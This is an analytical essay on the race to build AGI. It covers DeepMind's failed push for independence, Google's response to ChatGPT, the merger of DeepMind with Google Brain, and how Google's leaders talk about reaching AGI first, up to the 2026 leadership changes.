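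They answered that Musk's intentions were not enough. He might not want to control AGI and still decide to keep control once the company came close to building it. He had said that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they thought that once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual who left. They concluded that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which one person could choose to become a dictator, especially when they could create a different one.

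The same reasoning applies to Hassabis, even if he is a good man. If there is only one laboratory, staff who object to its decisions can't leave for a rival, and outsiders can't compare its safety work with a competitor's. If its leaders misunderstand how their system behaves, perhaps nobody else will have the knowledge and equipment to notice. A careful leader reduces these dangers while in charge, but leaders change. Page ran Google when it bought DeepMind, and Pichai runs it now. Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory. Anyone who had supported a single laboratory because they trusted Hassabis would now have to trust Kavukcuoglu and Pichai as well.

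A defender of the plan can reply that if the winner takes all, a race also ends with one company in charge, and that company will have built AGI in more of a hurry. OpenAI's founders had an answer to this. Brockman wrote to Musk in March 2016 that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

That might work if several developers reach AGI at about the same time and if attacking with the technology is no easier than defending against it. If either condition fails, spreading AGI widely makes matters worse. A correspondent whose name is concealed in the court papers made a similar argument to Musk in January 2016, warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Sutskever partly agreed. He thought that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing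 everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. But a laboratory that keeps its methods secret at that stage is much closer to the arrangement that OpenAI's founders feared at DeepMind.

Neither a single laboratory nor several competing ones was a safe option. The case for a single laboratory is stronger if AGI is likely to arrive suddenly and help attackers more than defenders, because one careless competitor could then cause a catastrophe. If progress is gradual enough for rivals and governments to respond, one unaccountable owner is the greater danger. In either case, a single laboratory needs an outside authority that can overrule its leaders.

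OpenAI had the same problem. Musk rejected the September email within minutes, left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) described leaders who presented OpenAI as an alternative to Google DeepMind but were quickly consumed by power struggles.

### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders had accepted part of the objection. They did not think one company's shareholders should control AGI, and after selling DeepMind to Google they spent years trying to win legal independence from it. Insiders called the effort Project Mario.

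The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google would have continued to support the laboratory but could no longer have directed it at will. This would have improved the single-lab plan by keeping the researchers in one place while separating decisions about AGI from Google's need for profit.

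It is less clear why Google should have agreed. DeepMind could argue that its staff had joined for the mission and might leave if Google took over completely. Google had most of the other advantages, since it already owned the company and supplied its money and computers. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that he estimated Google Brain had about 100,000 of the specialised processors used to train neural networks, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo. He had also heard that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's quotas when they were running. These are a competitor's guesses, but they fit Hassabis's reason for selling to Google.

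Mallaby's book describes considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017, when Pichai was focused on the nearer term. According to *Book review*, Page and Brin understood DeepMind's ambition better but were no longer active enough in the company to make up for it.

DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had called off the talks. The laboratory remained a subsidiary, and its founders never got the structure they had wanted, one that would still hold if Google's leaders changed their minds about AGI.

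### Why the plan failed

The plan could work only if every capable team trusted Hassabis and whoever owned his laboratory. Musk trusted neither Hassabis nor Page, and he had enough money to act on his distrust. DeepMind needed Google's computers to stay ahead, but selling itself to Google to get them gave outsiders a new reason to build a rival. A different buyer would probably not have solved the problem. If Musk had bought DeepMind, Page and Zuckerberg would have had much the same reason to distrust it, and Brockman and Sutskever's later experience suggests that their distrust would have been justified.

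The plan was to put the world's best researchers in one team, but even Google's own AI researchers were not united, and perhaps did not trust each other. For nine years after the sale, the company had two large AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, which used the same computers and merged only under pressure from a competitor.

DeepMind also could not stop its researchers from leaving or their ideas from spreading. Facebook was bidding for researchers too, and had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. Scientists wanted to publish, and Google let them. Google researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built on it. A secluded centre like Los Alamos would have had to forbid publishing, and many of the people Hassabis wanted would not have come.

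Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware, which several companies and many governments could afford. He also believed that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough computing power. If he was right, a laboratory could not stay far ahead for long just by employing the cleverest people. DeepMind's leaders were slower to accept this. They looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, and around 2019 they underestimated how much language models would improve by getting bigger.

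Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. *Book review* doubts this, and points out that countries have signed treaties on nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. That is a fair reply to the claim that rivals can never cooperate, but it does not show that they would agree to share a single laboratory. The nuclear treaties could work between governments that did not trust each other because they set limits that each side could check. A single laboratory would require rivals to send their scientists to one project and trust the person running it.

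## How did ChatGPT draw DeepMind into a commercial race?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. More than a million people had tried it within six days, as Carpenter reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (2022). Google already had a similar chatbot and had decided not to release it.

### The chatbot Google kept back

Google's chatbot was called LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Most people who had heard of it knew it because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed in the summer of 2022 that it was sentient. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* judged LaMDA more capable than ChatGPT, though few people outside Google could use LaMDA and compare the two.

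Chatbots like ChatGPT mix fact with fiction and can produce hate speech. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity by holding back its chatbot LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to a CNBC report cited by Entrepreneur.

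Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Digital ads brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a competing start-up, told Grant and Metz of The New York Times that people who get a perfect answer from a chatbot have no reason to click on an ad. Google's executives also worried about publishers. A chatbot that condenses many websites into one paragraph takes visitors away from those sites, and Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that this could worsen Google's long-running feuds with news outlets.

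Google had been careful mostly in the way any large company is careful with a profitable business. The false and toxic answers were a real problem for users, but Google's caution had little to do with the dangers of AGI that worried Hassabis.

DeepMind was a separate group in London with different priorities. It had built language models, including a chatbot called Sparrow that it described in September 2022 but did not release. It still focused mainly on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo. Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that DeepMind had been "super chill" about OpenAI, believing it was far ahead, and did not start to worry until ChatGPT came out.

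### A product that money could improve

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in passages from the internet and adjusting it slightly each time to make the correct word more likely. They repeat this over trillions of words. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, suits this work because it processes all the words of a training passage at once, so thousands of chips can share the job. Human testers then rate the model's answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to make it give more of the answers people prefer.

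Hassabis had not expected training on text to work so well. Mallaby, in *The Infinity Machine*, quotes him as saying he would have predicted that a model would still be pathetic after taking in fourteen trillion words. He had thought that mastering language and abstract concepts would need one, two or three more breakthroughs. At Stanford he suggested that it might have worked because testers live in the real world and their ratings pass on a little of their experience to the model, which has never acted in the world itself.

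AlphaFold took years of specialised design and solved one problem, whereas a company could improve a language model by adding text, chips and engineers, and sell the same model to students, lawyers and programmers. Researchers had also found that a model's errors fell fairly predictably as they increased its size, training data and computing power, so executives could approve a huge budget with some idea of what it would buy. In the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said language models had become a commercial technology that companies could scale "with engineering and money".

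After ChatGPT's release, investors could also see that customers wanted the product, so any laboratory hoping to stay far ahead had to expect well-funded rivals.

OpenAI seems to have started the commercial race partly by mistake. According to *Book review*, Mallaby writes in his biography that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Until then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

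### The code red

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, a step Grant and Metz compared to pulling the fire alarm. Several news reports attributed the phrase to Pichai. He later said he hadn't used it, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that he did not deny there had been a code red.

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a panel of senior executives that included Dean met to review Google's AI products. Pichai joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and reassigned staff from research and from Trust and Safety, the department that deals with harmful content, to help build and release AI products before the company's conference in May. He also invited back Page and Brin, who had spent little time at Google since 2019. They held several meetings with executives that December and approved plans to add chatbot features to the search engine.

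Slides described in a New York Times article, which Deccan Herald carried in January 2023, set out Google's plans to show more than 20 new products that year, along with a version of its search engine with a chatbot. Its priorities for the search chatbot were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation, for instance by blocking certain words, rather than prevent them.

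Those slides are some of the clearest evidence that competition changed Google's standards, because they record plans Google made within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But they concern offensive and misleading output, and do not show whether Google became less careful about more serious dangers. Some loosening was probably reasonable, since a wallpaper generator, one of the planned products, does not need the same precautions as a search engine that people consult about their health.

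### Bard

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken with another telescope years earlier. On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, had presented a chatbot version of its Bing search engine on 7 February, and investors were already asking whether Google could defend its main business. The wrong answer about astronomy made that look less likely, but it can't have cost Google $100 billion by itself. Two months earlier, Dean had given exactly this sort of embarrassment as a reason for moving slowly.

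Google's staff were unhappy. Mollman (2023) called the Bard demonstration "demoralizing" and reported that employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a meeting on 2 March. In April, The New York Times reported that Samsung was considering Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth about $3 billion a year at risk. That summer, *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) described Google's problem as how to compete in chatbots without destroying the business that paid for them.

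### One laboratory after all

On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced that Google would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, the research group in California that had done much of the work on transformers. Hassabis would lead the combined laboratory, and Dean would become Google's chief scientist.

Hassabis told Fortune in early 2026 that the main reason was a shortage of computing power. Even Google did not have enough for two frontier projects, so it had to put its chips and its best people into one, which became Gemini. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, puts more weight on pressure from Pichai, and says he demanded that DeepMind turn to building its own large language model. The two explanations are compatible, because Pichai wanted a competitor to ChatGPT and Google had enough computing power to build only one at the necessary scale.

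Mallaby thinks most business schools would have advised against the merger. The two groups had competed for years, did not like each other, and worked eight time zones apart.

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023 in three sizes, the smallest able to run on a phone. It renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024. That month it also had to stop Gemini from making pictures of people, after it answered requests for Nazi-era German soldiers with images that included Black soldiers. Google had tuned the model to show a diverse range of people without making sensible exceptions.

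Hassabis says Google took a year to 18 months to rebuild its internal systems so that a new model could go quickly into Search, YouTube and Chrome. By the end of 2025 Gemini had about 750 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Gemini 3, released that November, outperformed its rivals on many tests.

Google then alarmed OpenAI into speeding up, as OpenAI had alarmed Google with ChatGPT three years earlier. Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. In a memo at the start of December 2025, he told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations, but that ChatGPT still needed major improvements. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion, so it could hardly slow down.

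### Hassabis's version

In his book, Mallaby says he visited Hassabis at the end of April 2023. Hassabis told him, "This is wartime," and said OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby recalled the phrase as "our front lawn" and placed the conversation right after ChatGPT's release. The book's date is more useful, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepMind CEO Called It Wartime When ChatGPT Hit 100 Million Users* (2026) also gives it. That date means Hassabis made the remarks just after he had taken charge of Google's side of the race.

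Hassabis sounds more regretful in recent interviews. In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, a 2026 interview, the video journalist Cleo Abram reminded him that he had told The Guardian that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that".

Hassabis agreed. He would have liked the best scientists to work together on AGI, as physicists do at CERN, and to understand each step before taking the next. He told Abram this might have taken a decade or two longer, and at Stanford he said perhaps ten years. Meanwhile, laboratories could have kept making specialised systems for medicine, energy and materials.

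By his account, ChatGPT ended that possibility. The leading laboratories had "sort of fairly equivalent systems at the time", but OpenAI scaled its system up and released it, for which he gave it credit. He said nobody, including OpenAI, had expected the response, because researchers who work on a system every day notice its flaws and don't realise that other people will find it useful anyway. Since then, he said, everyone had been locked into a ferocious commercial race, and as a "pragmatic engineer" he had to deal with the world as he found it.

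### How far was he drawn in?

Much of this holds up. Google had a comparable chatbot and held it back, so OpenAI chose the timing. DeepMind's scientific work is good evidence that Hassabis meant what he said about specialised systems, because he was already following that slower path before ChatGPT. DeepMind put AlphaFold's predictions online for free in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and by then he had also started Isomorphic Labs to work on drugs.

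But LaMDA supports his case less than it seems to. Google Brain's side of the company developed it, and Google withheld it largely to protect its reputation and its search business. DeepMind's leaders also thought they were well ahead at the time, which made it easier to be patient. We can't tell from their patience before ChatGPT how they would have behaved if they had known how close OpenAI was.

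Hassabis had also been competing since 2010. He wanted DeepMind to be the first company to build AGI, and he, Page and Brin had fought to stop Sutskever from joining OpenAI. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind put up a $1 million prize and, by Mallaby's account, brought in all the media it could find. Hassabis told Fortune that the match had fired the starting gun for the modern AI era, and that OpenAI's founders had watched it and wanted some of the action. OpenAI had launched three months before the match, so he has the order of events slightly wrong, but his remark still implies that DeepMind started a race six years before ChatGPT.

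Hassabis may also have turned down a chance to cooperate. Anonymous sources familiar with the episode have said that around 2019 OpenAI's leaders proposed that if either laboratory came close to AGI, it would tell the other and the two teams would work together. They say Hassabis preferred to go on alone. After the way OpenAI began, he had reason to doubt its promises. But he also wanted the best scientists to work together on the last steps to AGI, and he apparently declined an offer that went some way toward that.

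Google decided to answer ChatGPT with a similar product. It had strong reasons to, because a better way of finding information threatened most of its revenue. It could have moved more slowly. Many experts expected it to keep using the same technology to improve its search engine gradually, as it had for years, and it was profitable enough to survive losing some customers. But its managers would have had trouble explaining a slower approach to shareholders in February 2023.

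Even if Google had to respond, it is less obvious that DeepMind did. Google Brain knew more about language models and could have built the chatbot while DeepMind carried on with science. Hassabis's point about computing power explains why Google could run only one frontier project, but not why he had to lead it.

The best defence of Hassabis's choice to compete is that otherwise someone else would have taken the job, perhaps someone who worried less about safety, and DeepMind would have lost the computers it needed for AGI. Mallaby made a similar argument at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that things would not improve if Hassabis left to do theoretical physics at Princeton. That may well be true, but it is a reason for choosing to compete, so Hassabis was not simply swept into the race.

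Hassabis does not seem to have hated the race, either. Fortune (2026) wrote in April that he had said he likes nothing better than a commercial battle. In Axios's *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Mallaby said the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning that it distorts DeepMind's mission, though Mallaby thought the same was true of most successful founders.

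On balance, ChatGPT forced Hassabis to compete sooner than he wanted and over a product he would not have picked. He had wanted to win since long before ChatGPT. His regret about the race is probably sincere, but he mostly regrets its speed and terms.

### The case for releasing early

Someone defending OpenAI could answer that secrecy is also dangerous. If AI had stayed in the laboratory for another ten or twenty years, most people would have had no experience of it until a very powerful system arrived. A public release gives schools, employers and governments time to adjust while the systems are still fairly weak.

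Hassabis accepts much of this. He told Abram that it was probably better for society to try the technology in steps than to go from no AGI one day to AGI the next. He also said that developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have tried them, however good their internal testing is. And he liked that the public could use models only three to six months behind the best ones in the labs.

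These are good arguments for releasing models, but they do little to justify the pace. People adapt to small steps only if they have time between them, and competition shortens that time. OpenAI could have released ChatGPT in 2022 and then waited longer between its successors, and society would have adjusted better. But OpenAI did not control the intervals once Google and others had joined in, a situation Hassabis calls a prisoners' dilemma.

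Hassabis compares the race with a CERN-style international scientific project that did not exist in 2022 and that no government had agreed to fund. If ChatGPT had not been released, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have been separate companies building similar systems, only with less public attention. They might have had a few more years, but it is hard to see how that would have led to such a project.

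### What changed inside the laboratory

DeepMind had spent most of its history on research projects that lasted years. After the merger, Hassabis began to call it the "engine room" of Google, supplying models to products that billions of people use. He told Fortune he was proud of "getting the shipping culture going", meaning taking calculated risks and releasing things fast, as Google had done 10 or 15 years earlier. He also wanted intensity, pace and fewer distractions. He said the laboratory was still thoughtful and rigorous about what it released, and that he hoped it was getting the balance right.

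Some of Hassabis's engineers struggled to keep up the pace. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, spoke to three current employees and one former one in August 2026, when Google was again trying to catch up and had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race", and said constant crunch time leads people to burn out. Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. Four people are too few to represent a laboratory of thousands, but their complaint fits what Hassabis said about the intensity he wanted.

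The same engineer described Brin as very hands-on, but had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. Google said that Hassabis was present and regularly visited its California headquarters. If the engineer is right, Hassabis took responsibility for the commercial race without giving it his full attention, which would fit his statement that he would rather have been doing science.

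The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the laboratory had also made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article. DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before releasing them, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

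Google's change of mind is understandable, since it had published the transformer and OpenAI had used it to threaten Google's main business. A six-month delay is also fairly modest, and a laboratory that believes its methods are dangerous might want to keep some of them secret even without competitors.

Safety does not explain everything DeepMind withheld, however. Researchers said it had also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Customers and outside scientists need such results to judge how far they can trust a model. The researchers said DeepMind had also withheld research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is odder, since a company that only wanted an advantage would presumably be glad to publish its rival's faults.

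DeepMind may have lost some of the people it needed because of the new rules. It had been hiring about 12 researchers or advanced engineers for every one who left, but by August 2026 it was hiring only about two, according to data from the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). A quarter of those who had left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers suggested that the limits on publishing had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but rivals were also offering a great deal of money, and some engineers wanted shares in companies that were about to go public.

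## Do Google's AI leaders say they will reach AGI first?

Sergey Brin came closest to saying so in May 2025, when he told an audience that Google intended Gemini to be the first AGI. Hassabis has told staff that he firmly believes Google will lead. That is less specific, because a company can lead in products, customers or research and still reach AGI second. Manyika has said that the only race Google wants to be in is the one to get the technology right.

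### Brin's "final race"

On 26 February 2025 Brin, by then closely involved in Google's AI work again, sent a memo to the staff who build Gemini. He wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" (quoted by 9to5Google from The New York Times), and that Google had all the ingredients to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts.

He told staff to come into the office at least every weekday, according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. He considered 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). He also wanted them to write more code with Google's own AI. Fortune noted that the memo did not change company policy, which still required only three days a week in the office.

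The memo is weak evidence of Google's chances, because a manager who wants people to work longer hours has a reason to tell them that the race is nearly over and that they can win it. It is better evidence of how Brin sees AGI, since he was writing privately to people who knew the work well. The phrase "final race" suggests he expects the race to end.

Brin said much the same in public three months later. On 20 May 2025, Hassabis was being interviewed on stage at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, when Brin joined him unannounced, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). The interviewer, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, asked Brin whether the race was why he had come back to Google. Brin said he wouldn't put it that way, since no computer scientist should be retired at such a time, but added that "we fully intend that Gemini will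 be the very first AGI", according to the transcript from The Singju Post.

VentureBeat thought this was the first time a Google executive had openly stated an intent to win the race to AGI. Hassabis had founded DeepMind with the same intention, though, and Brin was stating a goal, not a forecast. When Kantrowitz had asked a few minutes earlier who would reach AGI, Brin supposed that one company or country would be first, but said that AGI was not a precise threshold and that several might be close to it at the same time.

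Hassabis, sitting beside him, did not repeat the claim about Gemini. He said that some organisations would probably reach AGI first, and that those first systems needed to be reliable and safe. Asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030, Brin said before and Hassabis said just after. Brin joked that Hassabis was "sandbagging", or deliberately setting himself an easy target.

Some of this difference comes from how they define AGI. Hassabis had just repeated his demanding definition to the audience, and added that experts should need months to find an obvious flaw in an AGI. Brin set no such standard, and if he had a less demanding definition in mind, he could more easily believe that AGI would come soon and that Google would build it first.

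### Hassabis on Google's rivals

Hassabis had played down the Chinese competitor DeepSeek earlier that year. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a popular chatbot and model, and reported spending only $5.6 million on computing to train the model. Hassabis said in Paris on 10 February that this seemed to cover only the final round of training, a fraction of the total cost. He saw no "silver bullet" in DeepSeek's technology and said the company was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", as Fortune (2025) reported.

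By January 2026 he was estimating that Chinese laboratories were only months behind. He could have been right both times, because a laboratory can catch up without a breakthrough by applying known methods well. But a lead of a few months is too short for the long pause before AGI that he once imagined.

Google itself soon fell behind at least one Chinese laboratory on an index it had briefly topped. In August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. The ranking covered only released models, and Google was still testing a stronger one. Even so, a forecast of who will reach AGI first has to allow for the order changing within a few months.

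Hassabis was more confident when he spoke to Fortune at Davos in early 2026, shortly after the success of Gemini 3. He said that about 90% of the modern AI industry rested on work by DeepMind or Google Brain, and that Google's researchers were better than anyone else's "by a long way". The 90% figure is his own estimate and hard to check, though the transformer alone makes a large number plausible. He described being the first company to build AGI as DeepMind's goal in 2010, and did not predict that Google would do it.

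At Google's I/O conference in May 2026, Hassabis said people had described Google as falling behind, then pulling ahead, then falling behind again, and that these accounts kept changing because the technology did, according to Semafor. He had a point, but it also makes confident statements by Google's own leaders, including his at Davos, harder to take at face value.

### The August 2026 reorganisation

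Pichai and Hassabis told staff about the change of leadership in messages that Google published on its website the same day, 5 August, so investors and journalists could read them too.

Pichai wrote that the new roles would let Google accelerate its AI work and help shape the future of AGI. Hassabis already spent much of his time on outside engagements, and he and Pichai had long discussed a role that would let him give this his full attention. Pichai came close to admitting that Google was behind when he wrote that it was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve".

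Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps towards AGI right for humanity. He would focus on "the big picture", working with Pichai on AGI strategy, and spend more time at Isomorphic Labs. He wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". That suggests Hassabis had handed over much of the work on Gemini before August, and that the new titles partly made an existing arrangement official.

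Hassabis ended by writing that Google was the only company with the "full stack", meaning its own infrastructure, cloud business, frontier models and applications. He wrote that it had "all the ingredients to lead from here" and that he firmly believed it would. Brin had used nearly the same phrase in his memo 17 months earlier, but with "win" instead of "lead". Hassabis was also writing about Google's position as a business, and he did not tell staff that Google would reach AGI first.

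In his own message, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. His main concern was to deliver the planned Gemini models on the way to AGI, and he said that to do so the laboratory had to operate "with absolute intention and velocity".

Reporters described a laboratory in more trouble than these messages suggested. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but still had not released it. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had gone to OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had announced in the same week that he was joining Anthropic. On the day of the reorganisation, Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left to start a company called Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor. Cai reported in *Google shakes up AI leadership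 as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Alphabet's shares fell by about 4%. Some people inside the company told Axios that low morale was partly to blame for the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Three DeepMind engineers gave Nolan a different explanation for the delay, saying Google had neglected AI that writes code. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chatbots, even though Brin had told Gemini's staff only months earlier to rely more on Google's own AI for coding. Google accepted that it needed to improve at coding and said its teams were working on it.

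The engineers also thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its research freedom. It's hard to judge this from outside, but Cai reported that Hassabis would have few direct reports. Cai also reported that leaders of Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses, had cheered Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they expected him to steer Gemini towards products.

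The bad news did not refute Hassabis's claim that Google could lead. Hill-Smith, who had ranked Google's best released model below those of several rivals, also said that Google might do very well in AI overall without the best model, because it had its own chips, cloud business and applications. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on their models. Google's other businesses are a reason to expect it to make money from AI, but they give little indication of whether it will be the first to build AGI, which depends mostly on the quality of the models.

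### Statements since August

Manyika made his remark about getting the technology right, which 凤凰网 relayed, at the opening of the DeepMind Institute, six weeks after the reorganisation. It is hard to reconcile with Brin's memo or Pichai's call to accelerate. A generous reading is that Manyika was describing what Google would prefer, since a company can dislike a race and still take part in it. Hassabis has often described his own position that way. If Manyika was describing what Google was doing, he was wrong, because Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

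Kavukcuoglu has said more about products than about the dangers of competition. On a Google podcast about frontier models, coding agents and building AGI, he said Gemini was moving from answering questions towards getting things done for its users (Montti, 2026, *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*).

He was more direct about the race in an interview with the *Financial Times* on 29 November. According to 이 (2026), in *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*, he said Google was back in the leading group and rejected the view that it had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. He also wanted to speed up the work on AGI. His claim is more modest than Brin's, because several companies can belong to the leading group. He now decides how Gemini develops, so his claim is probably better evidence of Google's plans than anything Manyika or Hassabis said that autumn.

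### Staff, investors, governments and the public

Messages to staff are mostly about speed. Brin asked staff to work longer hours, and Pichai and Kavukcuoglu asked them to move faster. Hassabis did tell staff that the next steps towards AGI had to go well for humanity, but neither he nor Pichai mentioned slowing down.

Google's leaders have given investors more practical reasons for confidence. In his August message, Pichai cited the company's recent earnings and the Gemini app's more than 950 million monthly users. At I/O that May, when Google's models were no longer clearly the best, he and his colleagues had promoted the models' low cost instead. In August, a DeepMind executive linked spending on AI to machines that improve themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). A month later, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika listed loss of control over self-improving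 systems among the dangers of AGI. These statements do not conflict, because such machines could be both profitable and dangerous, but someone who heard only the case for spending would not hear about the danger.

Google's AI leaders talk more about the danger when they address governments and the public. At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and said he worried about a race to the bottom, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Semafor reported that in July he called for government oversight and possibly a coordinated slowdown of frontier labs. In August, Pichai told DeepMind's staff to accelerate.

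Google's leaders talk about winning in public as well as in private. Brin made his boldest claim at a live-streamed event, and Kavukcuoglu spoke to a newspaper. Their emphasis seems to depend more on the subject than on the audience. They talk about getting ahead when discussing the company and about the risks when discussing humanity. Hassabis did both in his August message, which is about a page long.

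### Why they say both

Google's leaders may disagree with one another. Brin and Hassabis gave different answers on the same stage in 2025, with little time to coordinate them. People who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money and had opposed projects that might have brought in revenue or strengthened Google's position in AI. His allies inside Google rejected this. Since August the division has been partly official, with Kavukcuoglu responsible for Gemini and Hassabis for thinking about what AGI will do to society.

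Disagreement can't explain everything, because Hassabis himself has said both kinds of thing. He may believe that a careful laboratory has to be among the leaders to have any influence. The best evidence is his suggestion at I/O that if the first AGI systems were safe, developers might use them to produce many others with the same safe design underneath. On that view, the first AGI sets the pattern for those that follow, so someone who worries about safety has a good reason to want to build it first. He also told Fortune that Google could be a role model, and that commercial success paid for things like AlphaFold, which Google gave away.

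Many people in the industry find this argument persuasive, and there is some evidence for it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to slow their releases of frontier models, Legg said the idea was "worth considering". He might have paid less attention if Anthropic had been far behind. But the argument is also convenient, since any laboratory that thinks itself the most responsible can use it to justify going faster. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google. Taking the lead can also make rivals hurry, as it did when Google pulled ahead with Gemini 3 in late 2025 and OpenAI declared a code red.

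A cynic would say that the warnings make Google look responsible without anyone having to change a release date. Hassabis, who gives such warnings, no longer runs Gemini. Constantin reported that the DeepMind Institute tells readers its essays "should not be read as Google's official view". In one of the first essays, two DeepMind researchers criticised OpenAI, a competitor, for a worrying decline in how openly GPT-6 Astra shows its reasoning. Legg said in September that capabilities must not get ahead of safety, and about ten weeks later Kavukcuoglu said he wanted to speed up.

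The cynical view fits the company better than it fits Hassabis and Legg. Both men worried about AGI before they had anything to sell, when a warning was more likely to put off investors than impress them. The government oversight Hassabis wants would bind Google as well as its rivals, and the two researchers who criticised Astra also saw a role for regulation. Hassabis probably does believe that AGI is dangerous and that Google should help lead the way to it. But his beliefs are a weaker guide to what Google will do now that Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory and reports to a chief executive who has asked him to accelerate.

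## Do they expect one AGI or many?

If Gemini became the first AGI, as Brin hopes, other companies could still build their own. Hassabis has said that different people and countries should eventually each have one, although he would have liked a single project to build the first. These views do not contradict each other, because "one AGI" can mean at least four things:

- one project, in which a single team builds AGI and nobody else comes close
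- one system in use, on which everybody relies
- one owner, who controls every AGI, however many copies are running
- one set of rules, which every AGI has to meet, whoever built it

Someone can want one of these and oppose another. An international project might build AGI and give each member country a copy to run as it liked, so a single project would lead to many owners. Google might sell thousands of differently trained versions of Gemini but run them all in its own data centres, in which case one company would own many different systems. Civil aviation has roughly one set of safety rules, but several airliner manufacturers and hundreds of airlines.

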